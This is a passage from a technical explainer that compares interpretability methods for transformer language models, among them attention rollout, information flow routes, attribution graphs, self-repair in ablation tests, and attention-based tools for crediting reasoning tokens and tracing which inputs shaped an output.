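| Attention weights, with the residual connection counted as half (as in rollout) | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Contributions of the heads and the actual residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, with normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

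Rollout's assumption of equal shares is therefore far off in these models, and the error grows with depth. If each of BERT-base's 12 layers had a mixing ratio of 48.6%, the route that stays at one position throughout would contribute 0.514¹², or 0.03%, of the final vector. At 18.8%, it would contribute about 8%. Individual ratios in BERT-base ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%, so no fixed ratio could replace the measurement.

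Length is also an imperfect measure of a contribution's importance. Two contributions of length 1 that point in opposite directions cancel out, but both still count as large.

### Adding the feed-forward layers

The vector that enters a feed-forward layer already contains content from several tokens, and the layer can strengthen some of it and weaken the rest. The difficulty is that the activation function *g* doesn't split into one term per token. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, divided up its output with integrated gradients. This method scales all the inputs up together from zero to their actual values and adds up each input's effect along the way:

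$$\mathrm{IG}_j = z_j \int_0^1 g'\Big(t\sum_k z_k\Big)\,dt$$

Here *zⱼ* is what token *j* contributes to a neuron's input. The shares always add up to the neuron's output, so we can write the output of an entire layer as a sum over tokens. But the split is still a convention, like the equal split for the conjunction neuron.

Kobayashi and colleagues compared the token-to-token maps before and after each feed-forward layer. They measured change as one minus the rank correlation between the maps, so 0 means the same ranking. The average change was 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in the smallest GPT-2. The layers often amplified links between parts of one word or between words of a fixed expression. This amplification correlated only weakly (0.06 to 0.14) with how often the two tokens occur together in Wikipedia.

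The next steps in the network undid much of the change. In most layers, the vector that bypassed the feed-forward layer was more than twice as long as the feed-forward output. Normalisation weakened the effect further by shrinking a few entries in which that output was unusually large. When the researchers ignored the 1% of entries that normalisation scaled down most, the feed-forward layers' measured effect fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT-base and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2.

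They suggest that some of the processing is redundant, but a map of token shares can't establish that. A feed-forward layer might turn a company's name into facts about its owner without changing the shares of "Beats" and "Music", and the map wouldn't show the difference.

### Information flow routes

The maps described so far assign a number to every pair of tokens. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) instead extracts a small graph for each prediction, with vectors as nodes and the network's operations as edges. The algorithm starts from the final vector at the last position and splits it into the terms that were added to produce it, such as the residual connection and the output of a feed-forward layer or of individual attention heads. It keeps the terms whose importance exceeds a chosen threshold, moves to the vectors they came from and repeats the process until it reaches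 the input tokens.

The importance of a term *z*ⱼ depends on how much closer it brings the sum to its final value *y*:

$$p_j = \max\big(0,\; \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_j\rVert_1\big), \qquad \text{importance}_j = \frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}$$

The double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. For example, the terms (4, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (3, 1). Their values of *p* are 2, 0 and 1, so their importances are two thirds, zero and one third. Measured by length alone, the second and third terms would be equally important, even though the second points away from the sum.

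This avoids the problem of cancelling vectors, but the algorithm would also discard terms that matter because they work against the others, as can happen when a late neuron suppresses a wrong answer. The algorithm also treats each feed-forward layer as a single block and doesn't split the layer's output among the tokens it combined.

In Llama 2, some heads were important for almost every kind of prediction, especially those that attend to the previous token and those that join parts of words. Other heads specialised in particular material, such as computer code or text in several languages. Such a broad survey is possible because the method runs the model only once per prompt and needs no second prompt for comparison.

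*The Same But Different* (2024), a comparison of how language models process different languages, used both information flow routes and path patching, a version of activation patching that changes a vector along only one path. According to the paper, path patching requires pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, while information flow routes work on any prompt but tend to find larger circuits with more general-purpose components.

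A small share of the flow can determine whether an answer is right. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that draws the flow as bands whose width depends on the lengths of the vectors. In one example, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was asked to reverse 13843234 but swapped two digits, writing 43234381. At the point of the error, one of the last feed-forward layers had promoted the correct digit, 8, but that layer carried only 1.7% of the flow. When Brunello and colleagues inserted the vector for 8 into the residual stream, the model wrote the digits in the right order, then added an extra 3 at the end. This confirms that the model could use the digit, though the extra 3 may be a side effect of inserting a vector that the model wouldn't have produced at that layer.

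### How an attribution graph works

Graphs of positions and layers show where content travels but don't identify the content. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes attribution graphs, which use features as their nodes.

The first step is to train a transcoder. Whereas a sparse autoencoder reproduces the vector it receives, a transcoder learns to produce a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input, using only a few active features at a time. Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder, has features that read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones:

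$$\hat m^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} D^{k\to\ell} a^{k}$$

In this formula, *a*ᵏ holds the activations of the features that read at layer *k*, and *D*ᵏ→ˡ holds the vectors they write at layer *ℓ*. If a model strengthens the same feature over ten layers, one cross-layer feature can represent the whole process.

The researchers then build a replacement model that uses the transcoder's outputs in place of the feed-forward outputs. Small errors at each layer add up, and this model predicts the same next token as the original in only about half of cases.

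They therefore make a corrected version for each prompt. An error term at every position and layer supplies whatever the transcoder missed:

$$e^{\ell} = m^{\ell} - \hat m^{\ell}$$

They also hold the attention weights and the normalisation factors at the values recorded in the original run. This local replacement model reproduces the original output exactly. It is also linear between one set of features and the next, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms.

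These contributions are the edges of the graph. Suppose a company feature is active at "Music" with strength 2, and a head at "by" gives "Music" an attention weight of 0.6. Suppose also that, per unit of the feature's activation, the head's OV circuit produces a vector whose dot product with a later feature's reading direction is 0.5. The edge between the two features then has a strength of 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the later feature's total input is 1, this edge accounts for 60% of it.

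The resulting graph is far too large to read, so the algorithm finishes by pruning it. It scales the absolute strengths of the edges into each node so that they add up to one. It then multiplies them along every path to the output and adds up the results, much as rollout does with attention weights, and removes the nodes with little total influence. *Circuit Tracing* reports that pruning can often remove nine tenths of the nodes while losing only about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. Researchers then group related features by hand, which adds their judgement to the result.

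### Why did the head attend there?

An attribution graph computed with fixed attention patterns does not explain why a head attends to a particular token. For example, in "Beats Music is owned by Apple. Beats", an induction head at the second "Beats" attends to "Music" because the representation at "Music" encodes that the previous token was "Beats". The graph shows the content of "Music" moving to the last position, but it has no edge for the match between the two occurrences of "Beats".

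Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, derive a formula that separates the two effects. For one head, the effect of a very small change in the vector at position *s* on the output at a later position *t* is

$$\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial x_s} = A_{ts}\, W_O\left[\,W_V + \frac{(v_s - \bar v_t)\, q_t^{\top} W_K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right]$$

where *v̄*ₜ is the weighted average of the values that the head reads. The term with *W*<sub>V</sub> is the change in what the head copies. The other term is the change in where it attends, and fixing the attention weights removes it. If the head gives half its weight to a value of 2 and half to a value of 0, raising the score of the first by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.05. An attribution graph would record no effect at all.

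Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to cover this gap. If we write the normalised vectors at both positions as sums of features, the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$s_{ts} \approx \sum_{a,b} \alpha_a\, \beta_b\; \phi_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, \phi_b$$

The *α*ₐ are the strengths of the features at the attending position, and the *β*<sub>b</sub> are those at the position it attends to. In the induction example, a large term would pair "the current token is Beats" with "preceded by Beats". For multiple-choice questions, the researchers found pairings between features related to giving an answer and features that mark an option as correct.

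A large score doesn't fully explain a large weight, because the softmax makes each weight depend on the scores at all positions. A score of 5 gives a position 99% of the weight if its only competitor scores 0, but 27% if the competitor scores 6. Explaining why the head attended to "Music" rather than "owned" therefore requires comparing the feature pairs behind both scores. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for every score, not counting the parts of the vectors that the features don't capture.

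### Does a graph match the model?

Error terms guarantee that a local replacement model's output matches the original model's exactly, so the match isn't evidence that its graph is right. *Circuit Tracing* therefore measures how much the graph relies on error terms. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and embeddings instead of error terms, with more weight for influential nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only paths that run from the input tokens to the output entirely through features.

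If every node in a chain of three steps received 30% of its input from error terms, the completeness score would be 0.7, but the replacement score would be 0.7³, or about 0.34. A graph can therefore account for most of each step and leave most of the route from prompt to answer unexplained.

Neither score tests whether the original network works the way the graph suggests, so researchers change a feature's direction inside the original model and check whether other features and the output respond as predicted, as they did with the Dallas question. The responses of the original and replacement models diverged as a change passed through more layers, so long chains in a graph need more checking than single steps. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and its published cases come from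 these successes.

### Agreement on familiar data can be misleading

A simplified model can also match the original on thousands of prompts and still fail on a new kind of prompt. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained transformers on strings of nested brackets and on code completion, so they could control exactly which structures were new. They then simplified the vectors inside the trained models, either by keeping only the directions with the most variation or by replacing similar vectors with one representative.

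The simplified versions matched the originals well on data like the training set and less well on new structures. Sometimes the original handled the new structures and the simplified version didn't. Other times the simplified version did better than the original, so a researcher relying on it would have expected the model to succeed where it failed.

Suppose a model uses one direction to track brackets nested more than ten deep, and the training data almost never goes that far. Activations would then vary so little along this direction that a method that keeps only the directions with the most variation would drop it. The simplified model would still be nearly perfect on familiar strings but would fail on deeply nested ones.

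The experiments used small models and artificial splits of the data, so they don't give an error rate for large language models. But researchers usually choose simplified models by how well they fit ordinary text, and the experiments apply directly to that practice. Researchers also train transcoders on such text, so features that matter only in unusual situations may end up in a transcoder's error terms.

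### Self-repair

Ablation tests, which remove part of a model to see what changes, have a different problem, which is that other parts can compensate for the loss. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found this in *Interpretability in the Wild* while studying how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When the researchers removed these heads, performance fell much less than expected, because other heads that normally do little began to copy the name. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) saw similar compensation between whole attention layers and called it the Hydra effect. The model they studied had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training, so compensation can arise without it.

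A head might normally add 2 to the logit of the right answer. If removing it makes later layers add 1.4 more than before, the logit falls by only 0.6. The head's direct effect is 2, and its total effect is 0.6. A researcher who measures only the change in the output would conclude that the head hardly matters.

Self-repair can also happen without a backup. Besides the change in the final normalisation scale, *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* identified neurons that normally erase part of what a head writes. If a head adds 2 to a logit and these neurons subtract 0.8 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 1.2. The study found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts, and later layers sometimes overcorrected.

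Because of this variation, no fixed correction factor can turn a total effect into a direct one. Researchers can measure the direct effect by removing the head's output while holding the later heads and feed-forward layers at their original outputs. They can then repeat the removal and let those components respond, and the difference between the two results is the repair. Removing several heads together can also reveal a backup, but only if the group includes the right ones.

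### Tracing flow to improve training

In 2026, two groups used attention to solve practical problems, which gave them outside checks on what attention reveals. In *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to improve reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many solutions to a problem and training favours the correct ones. The standard method gives every token in a solution the same credit. Their method, FlowTracer, gives more credit to tokens that carry a lot of flow from the question to the answer.

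FlowTracer averages the attention weights over the middle layers and treats the tokens as a network. Let *W*<sub>ik</sub> be the attention that a later token *k* pays to token *i*. Much of this attention leads to tokens that have no further influence on the answer, so the method first computes how much of each token's influence reaches the answer and then rescales the links:

$$h_i = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h_k, \qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h_k}{h_i}$$

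Answer tokens have *h* = 1. If a token has a link of 0.3 to a dead end and one of 0.1 to the answer, its *h* is 0.1, and rescaling sends all of its flow to the answer. Like rollout, the method averages over heads and ignores vector length.

Dong and colleagues checked whether the flow matters by masking attention to 20% of the tokens in solutions to grade-school maths problems and letting the model, Qwen3-4B, continue.

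| Masked tokens | Final answer changed | Correctness changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |

The method predicts this order. However, the tokens with the highest flow are mostly punctuation, line breaks and mathematical symbols, so the comparison with random tokens doesn't separate the effect of flow from the effect of token type.

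Training with FlowTracer raised the average score of Qwen3-8B on five maths benchmarks from 39.4% to 43.4% with short solutions and from 50.3% to 52.5% with long ones. A simpler method that credits the tokens with the highest attention scores reached 41.3% and 50.9%, so only part of the gain comes from tracing complete routes. In the results for the smaller Qwen3-4B, one rival method's scores are identical to those of two others. This looks like a copying error, but it doesn't affect the rows for FlowTracer and the standard method.

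FlowTracer uses the flow only to rank tokens, giving the top 40% 1.5 times the normal credit. When Dong and colleagues instead weighted each token by its flow value, Qwen3-4B's average score fell to 28.7%, below the 37.1% from standard training. The flow values may therefore identify useful tokens without measuring how useful each one is. The researchers don't claim that attention fully explains the model's reasoning.

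### Tracing which inputs shaped an output

Xu and colleagues addressed a security problem in programs that use language models. Such a program often fills a template with several inputs, such as a user's question and a web page, and then acts on the model's output. Containing malicious text requires identifying which inputs influenced that output. Treating every input as an influence blocks many harmless actions.

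Their theory explains why no simple threshold on attention works. Both terms in the formula for a head's sensitivity contain the weight *A*<sub>ts</sub>, so a small change at a token can't reach later positions unless some head attends to that token. But a head can attend strongly to a token and write nothing, or write something that another head cancels. A token with a tiny weight can also matter. In one constructed example, a token receives a weight of about two billionths, but changing the token raises the weight to almost one and reverses the output.

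Sightline therefore uses examples to learn which attention matters. It records how strongly each head attends to each input from the positions that predict the output, and a simple classifier infers from these values whether the model used that input. The researchers trained it on labels that three large language models agreed on and tested it on programs from 2,103 unseen groups of code repositories. It scored 84.1 to 86.7 out of 100 on three transformers. The best competing method, which replaces an input and measures the effect on the output, scored 79.6 to 80.5.

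Sightline did 6.6 to 13.7 points worse when it averaged the heads in each layer, as rollout does. Weighting attention by the length of the value vectors did not improve results on Qwen3-8B, perhaps because the classifier already learns how much each head's attention counts. The classifier also needs to treat some attention as a sign that the model did not use an input. When it was prevented from doing so, the chance that it ranked a used input above an unused one fell from 96.5% to about 92%.

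Repeated content caused removal tests to fail much as backup heads do. If a prompt contains a phone number three times, deleting one copy doesn't change the answer, even if the answer depends on the number. With two extra copies, a test that removes one input at a time ranked the used input above an irrelevant one in only 54 to 69% of comparisons, where 50% is chance, while Sightline did so in at least 99%.

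Gradients fail to measure the input's influence when the model assigns its answer a probability near 1. The gradient of the log probability contains a factor that shrinks with 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the chosen token. At *p* = 0.99 the gradient is almost zero, even though the input may have completely determined the answer.

Xu and colleagues can also set Sightline's threshold so that it misses about 1% of the inputs that were used. At that setting, Sightline correctly dismissed 44 to 66% of unused inputs. The 1% miss rate is an average, and it holds only if new programs resemble those used to set the threshold. In a test on an AI agent under attack, a security rule based on Sightline's output blocked all 34 malicious actions.

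For some of the validation, a language model made up plausible inputs from the surrounding code because the researchers couldn't record real ones at scale. The labels depend on the judgement of other language models. In a separate check that didn't rely on those labels, the researchers planted unique names and numbers in prompts, and Sightline detected all 476 cases in which one appeared in the output.

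### Choosing a method

For a quick look at one head, the attention weights multiplied by the lengths of the vectors are a better guide than the weights alone, and they take little extra computation. Rollout works for roughly ranking input tokens in a model without a causal mask, but its percentages mean little in a language model with attention sinks.

Information flow routes are the practical choice for surveying which heads and layers matter across many kinds of text, because they need neither paired prompts nor a trained transcoder. A researcher needs an attribution graph to see what the content is at each step, and the graph has to include attention scores to show why a head attended to one word and not another. It is best to treat such a graph as a hypothesis about one prompt and to test its main links in the original model.

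Activation patching remains the most direct test of whether a particular vector affects the answer. Self-repair and duplicated content make a null result hard to interpret, so it is worth removing suspected backups together and measuring direct effects separately. For monitoring only which inputs a running system's output depends on, a classifier like Sightline is more useful than a detailed graph because it has a measured error rate. A claim that a mechanism also operates on new kinds of prompts requires tests on those prompts, whichever method led to the claim.
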